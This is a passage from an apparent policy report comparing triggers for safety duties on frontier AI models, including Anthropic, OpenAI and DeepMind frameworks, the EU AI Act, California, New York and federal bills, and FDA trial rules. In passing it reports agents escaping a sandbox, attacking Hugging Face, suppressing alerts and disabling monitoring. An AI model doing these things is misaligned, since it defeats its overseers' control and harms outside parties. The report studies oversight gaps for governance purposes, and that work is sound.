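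This rule can lead Anthropic to report on a model that the public may never use, and its August report did include Model 2. But the rule guarantees disclosure only in a narrow set of cases, because Anthropic defines neither "large-scale" nor "fully autonomous". If an engineer reads an agent's plan each morning and then lets the agent run experiments all day, the company could reasonably say this research is not fully autonomous, even though nobody checks most of the agent's actions.

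The rule for internal models also leaves out misuse. An internal model that gave much more help with biological weapons than its predecessors would not need to appear in a Risk Report for that reason alone. Anthropic does count the risk from chemical and biological weapons when deciding whether a public release needs a new analysis. Leaving misuse out of the internal rule may be reasonable for misuse by staff, but not for misuse by someone who steals the weights.

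Anthropic must sometimes publish a separate analysis before its next Risk Report. It has to do so "within 30 days of determining that we have an internally deployed model" whose risks from misalignment or automated research significantly exceed those it has already analysed in public. This is a reporting duty, and staff can keep using the model in the meantime. The 30 days start when Anthropic makes its determination, so a slow assessment postpones the deadline.

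Mythos Preview is an example of how much a deadline can depend on when the count starts. Staff first had access on 24 February 2026, and Anthropic published its risk assessment 42 days later. A 30-day limit counted from first use would have expired on 26 March. If the count had started with the company's own determination, the limit could have expired that day or weeks later.

Anthropic can still stop a model under this policy. Its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and what should happen to the model, but the policy sets no level of risk at which they must always refuse. Anthropic's firmest promise is to delay if it has, or is about to have, a "highly capable" model (roughly, one that can automate its research) and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it. Anthropic is unlikely to have such evidence while OpenAI is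 so close behind or ahead. It also promises that if all competitors with such models have strong safety measures, it will delay until it matches them. Since version 3.1, the policy has also made clear that Anthropic may pause in other circumstances.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for a law with a stricter trigger. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, quotes his proposal that companies complete a risk assessment "each time they commence training or internal deployment" of a new frontier model. A company would know exactly when that duty began, whereas under version 3.4 Anthropic first has to conclude that the model is significantly riskier than earlier ones.

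### The 24-hour review and the November delays

Anthropic has taken some of its strictest steps outside its formal policy. For Mythos Preview, it introduced a 24-hour alignment review before wider use by staff. This review was much better timed than a report due weeks later, but version 3.4 of the policy does not require one for later models.

In November 2026 Amodei described several further actions as first steps towards the law he wanted, which Anthropic hoped "to formalize over time". These actions affect different stages of a model's development and are easy to confuse. For example, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) presents a six-week pause as a delay to a public release. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) correctly applies the pause to pretraining, the first and usually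 longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text.

Anthropic postponed pretraining its next model from November to January at the earliest. According to Rojas, the company wanted time to improve the security of its weights and the alignment of its models, and it moved more than 100 technical employees from advancing the models to projects that included alignment. Amodei said that no particular incident had prompted the delay and that it could last longer if progress was unsatisfactory. Delaying pretraining is the earliest kind of check because it applies before there is a model to use, steal or lose control of, but it doesn't affect the models that staff already have.

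Anthropic paused general release for a different reason. It had found that its misuse filters were not good enough for more capable models. Amodei, quoted by Johnson, also disclosed that Anthropic had "delayed full internal deployment of a frontier model" while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring and controls. Staff could still use the model in a limited way. This delay is the closest example of the internal-use problem, since Anthropic restricted its own employees' use of a model until it could supervise the model better. Amodei did not name the model or say how long the restriction lasted.

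Anthropic also announced that, for 14 days after training each model "that advances the frontier of capabilities", it will not apply the model to "research aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models". Häggström (2026) quotes the commitment in full in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* and considers the wait hopelessly short.

During Anthropic's 14-day wait, staff may still test the model, use it for safety research or have it do ordinary office work. The wording also does not restrict the model's permissions, so an agent could work on the company's security systems from the first day. It is less clear whether the wait covers engineering that helps research indirectly, such as maintaining the software that runs experiments.

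The start of the 14-day wait is also open to interpretation. The wait begins after training, but staff used snapshots of Claude Opus 4.6 before its training ended. If a snapshot does not count as a trained model, staff could use it for capability research before the wait begins. The wait can also end without anyone approving the model, and Anthropic has not made its end depend on a test result. The wait gives evaluators time to find problems, but someone still has to act on what they find. Anthropic calls the wait an experiment, and Lifland reports that Amodei wants the law to require a much longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first.

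An earlier proposal, *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026), would cover nearly all internal use. It suggests that a developer send an outside auditor a hash of a model checkpoint, a short code that identifies its exact weights. Staff could then use that checkpoint only for safety tests until a fixed number of days had passed, starting at 10 and possibly rising to 90. The rule would apply to a whole family of models once any checkpoint was substantially more capable than the last model to complete the waiting period.

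The hash would fix the starting date so the developer could not later dispute it, and each new checkpoint would need its own wait. annawang would let the developer keep training the model during the wait, partly because a ban on training would encourage it to submit fewer checkpoints. The auditor could also allow early use in an emergency, for example if a newly repaired model could stop another already causing damage. The developer would still have to decide whether the new model was "substantially more capable", but would face a penalty if it wrongly claimed that the model was not covered.

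### OpenAI's High and Critical thresholds

OpenAI uses its Preparedness Framework to assess biological and chemical risks, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. The second version, published in April 2025, sets two thresholds for models, High and Critical. OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards against misuse before it releases a High model outside the company, and sufficient safeguards against misalignment before it uses one internally on a large scale. For a Critical model, it must also have sufficient safeguards during development, and must halt further development if it does not yet have a suitable standard for those safeguards.

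A Critical rating is therefore the most demanding trigger in the framework, because it can stop a training run or a test. A model must also be very capable to reach it. *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026) explains that a model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can, without human help, find previously unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and build working attacks on them. A model is also Critical if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on difficult targets when given only a general goal.

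OpenAI had rated every earlier model below that level. GPT-5.6 Sol was rated High in July 2026, when it powered some of OpenAI's test agents during the attack on Hugging Face. A model can evidently take part in a serious attack during a test before it reaches the threshold that triggers the strictest rules on development.

On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out" Critical cyber abilities in Astra, a model still in development. It paused some internal work on the model before settling the question. Constantin reports that OpenAI isolated the test environments, restricted Astra's access to networks and tools, strengthened protection of the weights and began monitoring every agentic run. It also halted any Astra work that did not meet the new controls. The Straits Times' *OpenAI pauses AI model work amid cyber concerns* (2026) adds that the company delayed Astra's wider release.

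These measures restricted what the model could reach as well as who could use it. OpenAI applied them well before release, but after some internal use. It had announced Astra on 2 August, together with ten new results in mathematics and computer science from an internal version, so staff had been using the model for advanced research before the company publicly acknowledged that it might be Critical. A threshold based on ability takes effect only once somebody measures the ability, which may be some time after the model develops it.

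OpenAI slowed other training too. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) links the decision to an unreleased model's escape from its sandbox. According to 智东西's *突发！OpenAI下一代模型Astra项目生变* (2026), a Chinese technology report on OpenAI's announcement, the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its newest model meant for release. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and receives scores for its results. During the pause, OpenAI strengthened its research systems, had testers attack them and extended its monitoring to more of them.

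By 19 August the pause had only partly ended. OpenAI had still not resumed its largest planned reinforcement learning run, and many of the training and evaluation jobs for Astra were still on hold. It was using smaller runs to watch how models behaved and to check the new safeguards. 智东西 also reports that OpenAI now wants monitoring, alignment and security to improve ahead of its models' abilities. Altman said the industry would eventually need common safety standards and that OpenAI would act alone until those existed.

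Kovacs (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s Astra Crosses ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold After Finding Zero-Days* that OpenAI concluded at the start of September that Astra had reached Critical. By the end of the month, GPT-6 Astra was running dots for subscribers. This did not necessarily breach the framework, because a Critical rating requires stronger safeguards but does not permanently ban release. However, the public had to rely largely on OpenAI's judgement that the safeguards had become sufficient within a few weeks.

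OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has since suggested a trigger that would apply even earlier. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes his suggestion that companies adopt common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text, so a lower figure generally means a more capable model. Each company would promise not to cross a limit until it had reached a particular milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour.

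Loss is easier to measure early than the ability to attack a well-defended network, because a developer can track it throughout pretraining. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the proposal and published his company's figures, but thought loss had three drawbacks as the basis for a limit. He noted that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. A limit on loss alone would therefore not have required OpenAI to pause that stage in August.

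### Google DeepMind and Meta

Google DeepMind bases its Frontier Safety Framework on "critical capability levels", at which a model could cause severe harm without further safeguards. It originally required a safety review only before an external launch. In September 2025, with version 3, it extended the reviews to internal deployments, but only large-scale ones of models that reach its critical capability levels for AI research.

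Meta's first framework, from February 2025, classified models by how much they would help someone carry out a catastrophic attack. If a model would help significantly but not uniquely enable the attack, Meta would not release it and would limit access to a core research team. If a model would uniquely enable the attack and Meta could not reduce the risk, Meta would stop development. These rules restricted internal access, but they were based on what an attacker could do with a model, so they were less suited to an agent that causes harm on its own while Meta's researchers are using it.

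The main triggers compare as follows:

| Policy | Trigger | Earliest use it can affect | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 2.2 | Anthropic cannot show that a model is below a threshold | Training | Stronger safeguards |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | Anthropic determines that an internal model is significantly riskier | Internal use | A published analysis within 30 days |
| Anthropic, 14-day wait | Anthropic finishes training a model that advances the frontier | Internal research on AI capabilities | A ban on that research for 14 days |
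| OpenAI, High | A model reaches the threshold | Large-scale internal use | Safeguards before that use |
| OpenAI, Critical | A model reaches the higher threshold | Development | Safeguards, or a halt |
| Google DeepMind, version 3 | A model reaches a level for AI research | Large-scale internal use | A safety review before that use |
| Meta, 2025 | A model would significantly help an attacker | Internal access | No release, with access limited to a core team |

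Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all use scale to decide when internal use needs more attention. A few researchers can therefore use a new checkpoint without a full review, which is sensible if the model has access to very little. But because internal use grows gradually, nobody may notice when it becomes large-scale.

### The company decides whether it has crossed a threshold

A developer knows more about its models than anyone else, so it is bound to play a large part in assessing them. It also has a stake in the result, because a positive one may mean delaying a product or taking a useful tool away from its researchers. At OpenAI, a group of staff advises on safeguards and the company's leaders decide. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide.

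OpenAI's handling of Astra is good evidence that a company can choose caution even when it has something to lose. OpenAI acted on incomplete results, and its further tests confirmed the concern. The incidents of the previous month may have made caution easier to justify, since OpenAI already faced public criticism and had seen its containment fail. Pausing over an ambiguous result when nothing had gone wrong would be a harder test.

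The threshold for automated research is harder to judge. Under version 3.4 of its policy, Anthropic will consider the threshold met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. It will also consider the threshold met if it sees or expects AI progress at double the earlier rate, provided that automation plausibly explains much of the increase and further acceleration looks likely. An outsider would need confidential information about staff, computing power and research methods to check either condition.

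In July Anthropic clarified that it would not consider the threshold crossed if AI was greatly speeding up research but other factors were slowing it down enough to keep the overall pace constant. It argued that the threshold is meant to capture the start of dramatic self-improvement, and that a steady pace may simply continue. This definition is coherent, but it means that staff could come to depend on AI for most of their research without triggering the threshold, and that dependence would give a misaligned model many more opportunities to cause harm.

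METR has already suggested that the July models might have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A model that crosses the main threshold counts as "highly capable" under the company's policy. If Anthropic removes important information from a Risk Report on such a model, it must obtain an outside review of the report.

Even then, the outside reviewers cannot stop the model. Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days, and they may receive the report after its executives have approved it. Their criticism could still influence the next decision, especially because Anthropic needs approval for its choice of reviewers from its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent the company's public mission. Since April 2026, the Trust can also request a review. Anthropic's executives need the explicit approval of the Trust and the board only if their case for going ahead relies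 heavily on the argument that other companies' models are dangerous anyway.

### The company can rewrite the policy

Anthropic lists nine versions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them from 2026. Three of the four revisions after the February rewrite changed how the company defines or applies a capability threshold. Anthropic deserves some credit for keeping a public record, because outsiders could not easily follow these changes without it.

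Developers have good reasons to revise such a policy. In 2023 nobody knew which tests would work on the models of 2026. Anthropic found that requiring a full assessment every three months pushed staff to run frequent tests when they could have been improving them, so it changed the interval to six months. It also found that fixed lists of safeguards were too rigid for future models. A company that could never change its policy might keep using tests that its models had learned to pass.

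Some revisions have reduced what Anthropic had to do. Its first policy required stronger safeguards if a model could copy itself and survive independently. In October 2024 Anthropic made this ability a checkpoint for further evaluation instead, having decided that the level it had originally chosen did not warrant those safeguards. In May 2025, the month it first applied its stricter standard to a released model, it excluded sophisticated insiders from the people its security had to stop. Anthropic argued that few employees could steal a model, and that attackers were more likely to get dangerous help by defeating the safeguards on a public one. This may well have been right at the time, but the exclusion left a gap that tests before release could not fill.

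OpenAI's framework instead allows the company to relax requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the overall risk has changed, publicly announce the adjustment and judge that the adjustment will not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm. These conditions are substantive, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them.

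Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to its policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. The company shares the unredacted Risk Reports with at least 200 employees, lets staff report possible breaches anonymously and commissions a check of its procedures about once a year. These measures make it harder to ignore the policy quietly, but do much less to prevent an open change. Anthropic doesn't have to publish a new version until the day it takes effect, so employees and outsiders may have no time to object. The February rewrite took effect on 24 February 2026, perhaps by coincidence the same day that staff first received Mythos Preview, the largest advance in Anthropic's models up to then.

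## What triggers legal duties in the EU and the United States

The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have all passed laws that apply to frontier models. In the EU, California and New York, the fullest duties begin when a developer gives a model to outsiders, an event that ordinary product law already recognises. California and New York also have separate rules for internal use, though they leave important terms undefined. It is unclear how far the EU law covers a model that only the developer's staff use.

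### Market release and own use in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, relies on two terms from product safety law. "Placing on the market" means that a developer first makes a product available in the EU for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity, even free of charge. "Putting into service" means that the developer supplies a product for first use, to a customer or "for own use in the Union".

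The Act applies these terms differently to models and systems. A model becomes part of an AI system when a developer combines it with other components, such as tools or a chat interface. As Pistillo explains, Article 2(1) covers developers that place systems on the market or put them into service, but for general-purpose models it refers only to placing on the market.

This difference matters because the Act's main duties for frontier developers attach to models. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a developer whose model poses "systemic risk" must evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines.

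Neither term depends on the number of users. A free trial with a single company in Germany could count as placing a model on the market, whatever the developer calls the trial. A pilot with only American partners probably would not, so a developer could complete one before placing the model on the EU market.

One duty begins much earlier, possibly before training ends. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks after a model reaches the computing threshold, or after the developer learns that it will. But the Commission describes this as a duty to report models "to be placed on the EU market", so a developer that planned to keep a model to itself could argue that it had nothing to report.

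### Pistillo's argument that the Act covers internal use

The Act does not clearly state whether it applies to a model that never leaves the company. Pistillo argues that it often does, in four steps:

1. A developer that gives its staff in the EU an AI system is supplying the system for its own use. Under Article 3(11), it has put the system into service.
2. Staff rarely work with a bare model. To write code or run experiments, the model needs tools, data and access to other software, and adding these makes it part of a system.
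3. Under Recital 97, if a developer builds its own model into its own system and puts the system into service, the model counts as placed on the market.
4. The duties for general-purpose models therefore apply, even if no customer ever uses the model.

Many frontier developers have most of their staff outside the EU, so Pistillo also considers two other parts of Article 2(1). A foreign developer's employees in the EU might count as "deployers" of an internal coding agent. The Act might also cover a system running in California if staff in the EU use its output, such as its research results.

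The third step of the main argument is the most open to challenge. Courts use recitals, the explanatory paragraphs in a law's preamble, to interpret the law's articles, but a recital cannot override an article, and Article 2(1) does not mention putting a model into service. Article 3(63) also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Pistillo replies that leaving out internal general-purpose models would be strange, because the Act would still cover internal systems built on narrower and usually less dangerous models.

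Recital 97 also contains an exception, under which the duties for models should not apply when a developer uses its own model for "purely internal processes" that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. In its FAQ, the European Commission likewise treats internal use as placing a model on the market if the use is essential to a product or service for third parties, or affects people's rights in the EU.

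The Commission's position supports Pistillo's conclusion for some internal uses but not all. A model that writes most of the code behind a commercial chatbot may well be essential to that product, while one that summarises staff meetings probably isn't. Anthropic's Model 2 would be a harder case. Staff use it heavily for coding and producing data, but Anthropic could argue that it could offer the same products without the model.

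The FAQ summarises the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), which are not legally binding. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively, so the question remains unsettled.

### The EU's exclusions for research and testing

A developer might also rely on Article 2(6), which exempts a model or system that the developer built and started using solely for scientific research. Pistillo thinks that even an agent that does AI research usually would not qualify, because a general-purpose model has many purposes and Recital 25 distinguishes scientific research from research aimed at products.

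The Act does not define either kind of research, so Pistillo draws on REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation. Under REACH, scientific research takes place in controlled conditions and uses less than one tonne of a substance a year. Product research includes developing a substance further and improving how a factory makes it. By analogy, training a small model to misbehave so that researchers can study it would be scientific research, while using an agent to make commercial training runs more efficient would be product research.

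The analogy is helpful but imperfect. Pistillo points out that the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, is used for scientific research on an enormous scale. Basic AI research may also end up in the next commercial model, so its purpose can be hard to establish while the research is under way.

Article 2(8) of the EU AI Act excludes research, testing and development before a developer places a model or system on the market or puts it into service. Pistillo thinks the Act can still cover internal use, because the exclusion ends when staff start using the system. In practice, it may be hard to tell when that happens, because development and use can overlap. For example, Anthropic's staff were already using snapshots of Claude Opus 4.6 while the company was still training it.

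The exclusion in Article 2(8) probably matters more than Article 2(6) for incidents like the attack on Hugging Face. Most of the attacking agents ran on a research model that OpenAI was testing and did not intend to release, which is close to what the exclusion describes. The others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which partners had been using since June. If any of that use had already placed Sol on the EU market, OpenAI would have found it much harder to rely on the exclusion.

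Article 2(8) does not exclude testing in real-world conditions. Under Article 60 of the Act as adopted in 2024, a developer can run such tests on certain high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, before putting them on the market. The developer needs a plan approved by a national authority and, in most cases, the informed consent of the people taking part. It must also be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. A test can last six months and can be extended once for another six.

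These conditions would suit many trials of agents, but lawmakers wrote them for a list of sensitive uses, which would not normally cover a general-purpose agent that books restaurants and answers email. It is also doubtful that a cyber test the developer meant to keep in a sandbox becomes a real-world test if the agents get out.

### The Code of Practice

Developers can show that they meet their duties on systemic risk by following the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Its safety chapter covers the "entire model lifecycle", including development before release. Under Measure 4.2, a developer that has signed the Code may proceed with developing, releasing or using a model only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. This requirement could stop a training run, but the developer sets the criteria for acceptable risk and decides whether the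 model meets them.

Kwon and Casper note that under the Code, a developer may also need to reassess a model after using more computing power to train or run it, or after giving it new "affordances", meaning opportunities to act. The Code lists access to additional tools as one reason to update a report. Anthropic's older policy, by comparison, required no new assessment when staff connected a model to more systems. Still, the Code requires an update only if the developer has reasonable grounds to believe that the change has "materially undermined" its earlier case for safety, so a series of small changes might never require one.

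The Code requires a detailed Model Report when a developer places a model on the market. The report must describe how the developer has used the model, including to build, oversee or evaluate other models, so regulators can learn about earlier internal use. For a model that stays inside the company, regulators mainly receive the developer's safety framework, which describes its procedures in general terms. The developer must report serious incidents throughout the model's life.

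However, the Code applies only to models within the Act's scope. If a model is going to be released in the EU, the developer's duties extend back into its development. If the model is never released, those duties apply only if internal use brings it into scope. The Code therefore gives regulators a firmer basis for examining the development of a model that will be released than for examining a model like Model 2.

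### "Deploy" in California and New York

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act explicitly cover internal use. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing on changes with the legislature (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). In March 2026 she signed the amendments, which made the act very similar to California's law. SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and the RAISE Act will take effect on 1 January 2027.

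Both laws define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting any later fine-tuning. Most of the duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's law covers only models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in the state.

California's SB 53 defines deploying a model as making it "available to a third party" for use, modification, copying or combination with other software, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an online archive of AI legislation. New York State Senate's *Section 1420 Definitions* (2026) has the same wording. A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. A large developer's report must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk and the role of outside evaluators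 in them.

SB 53's definition of deployment has no minimum number of users and no exception for previews, so giving one partner access can be enough. The law was not yet in force in early 2025, when OpenAI published its deep research card 23 days after launch and Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a safety document. If it had applied, and the models were above the computing threshold, both companies would have had to publish their summaries by the first day of outside use, even though OpenAI required a $200 subscription and Google labeled its model "experimental".

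Both states exempt access given "for the primary purpose of developing or evaluating the frontier model". This allows a developer to send an unfinished model to an outside testing laboratory without first publishing a report about it. But developers also run limited pilots to learn about the model, so the exemption could cover some pilots too. The laws don't define "primary purpose" or specify whose purpose counts.

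Anthropic's partners used Mythos Preview to secure their own software, which looks like ordinary use, even though Anthropic called the programme a research preview. OpenAI's preview of GPT-5.6 Sol is less clear, because the partners presumably wanted to get work done, while OpenAI wanted to learn whether its filters interfered with that work. Both companies published system cards when they announced these programmes, so the exception made little difference. A more secretive developer could call a similar pilot an evaluation and publish nothing until general release.

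New York also exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state when they do academic research on AI. It has no comparable exemption for a company's own research.

### Internal use in California and New York

Large developers in both states must publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must cover the security of unreleased weights and the management of catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the developer's oversight. These duties make parts of the voluntary policies legally binding. A developer can change its framework but must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. It could therefore use the new version for up to a month before outsiders saw it.

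The framework must also describe how the developer reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to deploy a model "or use it extensively internally". Kwon and Casper observe that neither law defines extensive use. It might depend on how long staff have used the model, how much they use it, how many systems it can access or how far they rely on its work. Twenty researchers running thousands of agents might use a model more extensively than 2,000 employees asking it to edit emails, but a developer that counts users would conclude the opposite. Neither law sets a standard that the model must meet in this review.

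New York has also adopted California's requirement that developers summarize catastrophic risk from internal use every three months. Both states keep the summaries confidential. In California, a developer can choose another reasonable schedule and inform the Office of Emergency Services, which handles the reports. In New York, a developer needs the Department of Financial Services to agree to a different schedule, according to the amending bill published by the New York State Senate (2026). Three months is long compared with recent periods of internal use. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview for six weeks before the company announced it, so the whole period could have fallen between two summaries.

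New York also bars a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a disclosure statement. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that registration has opened and that developers must register by 1 January. Formally, this is the earliest requirement in either law, because it can block development. But the statement mainly covers the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, and a developer can complete it without describing any model. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day, which is very little for a company of this size.

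### Incident reports

California gives a developer 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" after discovering it. New York gives 72 hours from when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. Under New York's rule, a developer therefore can't gain time by delaying a formal conclusion, as it could under Anthropic's 30-day rule for internal models. Both states require a developer that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury to alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

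These deadlines apply at every stage, but only to a short list of events:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them without permission, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to produce this behaviour do not count.

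A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.

The injury requirement leaves a large gap for stolen weights. If thieves copied an unreleased model but had not yet hurt anyone with it, the theft would not meet the first condition. The state might not learn of the theft until it was too late to limit the damage.

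The attack on Hugging Face would also be difficult to classify. It caused no known deaths or injuries and no reported damage near $1 billion, so it would have to qualify as deception. Lawyers could argue about whether the agents deceived OpenAI or simply escaped its notice. The agents that suppressed alerts and disabled monitoring during internal use at OpenAI come closer to deception. California's lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack relies on unfair competition and public nuisance law, which have no such list.

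A developer also has to notice an incident before it can report one. Anthropic did not discover its January 2026 break-in until August, so even if the incident had qualified, neither deadline would have started before then.

### Illinois, Congress and the White House Accord

Illinois has a similar law, SB 315, which starts in 2027, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). The law firm Morrison Foerster writes in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) that it will also require large frontier developers to have independent audits every year from 2028. These developers would need an audit even in a year when they released nothing, but it could come many months after staff had started using a new model.

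Congress has not passed a comparable law. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill from September 2025, shows how a definition can weaken a rule. Kwon and Casper explain that the bill would require developers of advanced systems to give federal evaluators code, training data and weights on request, and would bar developers that failed to take part from deploying their systems. But the bill defines "deploy" as releasing a system or providing access to it "outside the custody of the developer". A company that kept its best system for its own researchers would still have to cooperate, but the ban on deployment would not affect it if it refused.

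A pilot with outside partners would probably count as deployment under this bill because the partners would have access. The ban would therefore apply to a trial with ten customers, but not to thousands of agents working inside the company that built them.

Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three newer proposals that were before Congress in early December. All three would let the government block dangerous models, but they differ in what else they would require and when:

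- **The MONITOR Act** would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. On its own, that requirement would do nothing about earlier internal use.
- **The SAFE AI Act**, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, where they could see models before release. It would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, so liability would depend on the harm and not on a launch.
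- **The FRONTIER Act** would set up federal evaluations but no binding federal safety standards.

The voluntary commitments in the September 2026 White House Accord on Super Intelligence have calendar deadlines. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later. A fixed date is harder to dispute than a word like "extensively", but it isn't tied to when a company starts using a more dangerous model.

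### Kwon and Casper's three gaps

In January 2026, Kwon and Casper compared the EU rules, the two state laws and the 2025 federal bill. They found three recurring weaknesses in how these measures cover internal use: unclear scope, fixed checks on models that keep changing, and regulators' dependence on developers for information.

It is unclear what counts as "extensive" internal use and, in the EU, where research ends and operation begins. Kwon and Casper say this is because one activity can be both research and operation. When an agent improves a company's training software, it is doing useful work, but the company is also learning how to improve the agent. A law that exempts research and regulates use has to put this activity in one category or the other.

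To show the problem with fixed checks, the paper describes a hypothetical system that a company assesses in January. In February, staff retrain it daily, connect it to new tools and change how they work with it. By March its abilities may be substantially different, although no single change was large. California and New York let developers set their own criteria for when a model has changed enough to require new disclosures. A developer that considers each change minor may have nothing to disclose until the next quarterly summary, which need not include the underlying test data.

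More frequent summaries would shorten the delay but would not fix the criteria. To fix those, the developer would have to compare the March system with the one it assessed in January, instead of with the previous day's version. It would also have to compare permissions, since new tools can make a system more dangerous even if its weights stay the same.

Under the 2025 federal bill, officials could demand a model's weights, but they would first need to know which company had a model worth examining, and they depend partly on developers for that information. New York's register helps only partly, because it identifies developers but not their internal models. Neither New York nor California has an independent way to check whether a developer's summary is accurate. California gives some protection to employees who report serious risks if their work includes assessing or managing critical safety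 incidents. Kwon and Casper found no equivalent in New York's RAISE Act.

In the 2026 incidents, Hugging Face noticed the intruding agents before OpenAI did, which partly contradicts Kwon and Casper's view that outsiders get no signals from internal systems. But Hugging Face could not tell whose agents they were, and outsiders get this kind of signal only after a model has affected them.

### Duties at each stage

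| Law | Training and tests | Internal use | Limited pilot with outsiders | General release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Notice to the Commission and risk assessment, if the developer will place the model on the EU market | Unsettled; the Commission includes use that is essential to a product or affects people's rights | Full duties for models if the pilot reaches the EU market | Full duties for models |
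| California SB 53, since January 2026 | Security for unreleased weights; incident reports within 15 days | Review before "extensive" use; summaries every three months; the same incident reports | Transparency report, unless the access is mainly for development or evaluation | Transparency report |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Registration; security for unreleased weights; incident reports within 72 hours | Much the same as California, with the shorter incident deadline | The same as California | The same as California |
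| Federal evaluation bill of 2025, not law | Code, data and weights on request | The same duty, but the ban on deployment does not apply | No deployment unless the developer cooperates | No deployment unless the developer cooperates |

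## How medicine, aviation and self-driving cars regulate trials

The AI laws mostly apply from release and only partly cover earlier use. Regulators of drugs, aircraft and self-driving cars require permission for a trial, separate from permission to sell. A company that wants to test a drug on 20 people does not have to work out whether it is "deploying" the drug, because another rule covers the test.

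### New drugs in the United States

Before a company gives an unapproved drug to people, it must send the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) an investigational new drug application. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Investigational New Drug Application* applies this requirement to any experiment on "one or more human subjects", and defines an experiment as any use of a drug except the use of a marketed drug in ordinary medical practice. The requirement therefore covers the first dose given to the first volunteer, even if the company calls the trial a preview.

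The application must include the results from animal or laboratory tests that led the company to conclude the trial would be reasonably safe, and must identify the people who reached that conclusion. It also describes how the company makes the drug, how many people will take it, the planned maximum dose and how doctors will watch for harm.

The FDA then has 30 days to object. If it doesn't, the trial may begin. Anthropic's 14-day wait also ends without anyone's approval, but no outside agency has an application to review during that time. A drug trial also needs approval from an institutional review board, a committee that protects the participants.

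Drug trials usually grow in three phases. Phase 1 generally tests the drug in 20 to 80 people, mainly to identify side effects and learn how the body handles it. Phase 2 tests whether the drug works, usually in no more than several hundred patients. Phase 3 usually involves several hundred to several thousand people. The phases can overlap, and one application can cover more than one phase.

The company must also submit certain changes to the FDA and get the committee's approval before making them. These include any increase in dose beyond the current plan and any significant increase in participants. California and New York, by contrast, let AI developers set their own criteria for when a model has changed enough to need new disclosures.

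The FDA can stop a trial at any phase by ordering a "clinical hold", for instance if participants face an unreasonable and significant risk. The company then can't recruit anyone new, and current patients should normally come off the drug. If a trial drug may have caused an unexpected death or life-threatening reaction, the company must report it within seven days of first receiving the information, even if it hasn't finished its own assessment.

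The Code of Federal Regulations also bans companies from test marketing an experimental drug or promoting it as safe or effective. A company can charge participants only with the FDA's written permission, and in a trial it can recover only the direct cost of supplying the drug. A company that earns money from a trial has a reason to enlarge it before the results are in. Several AI pilots would have broken a similar limit on charging. OpenAI first offered deep research to people paying $200 a month, and Anthropic sold access to Mythos Preview by the token.

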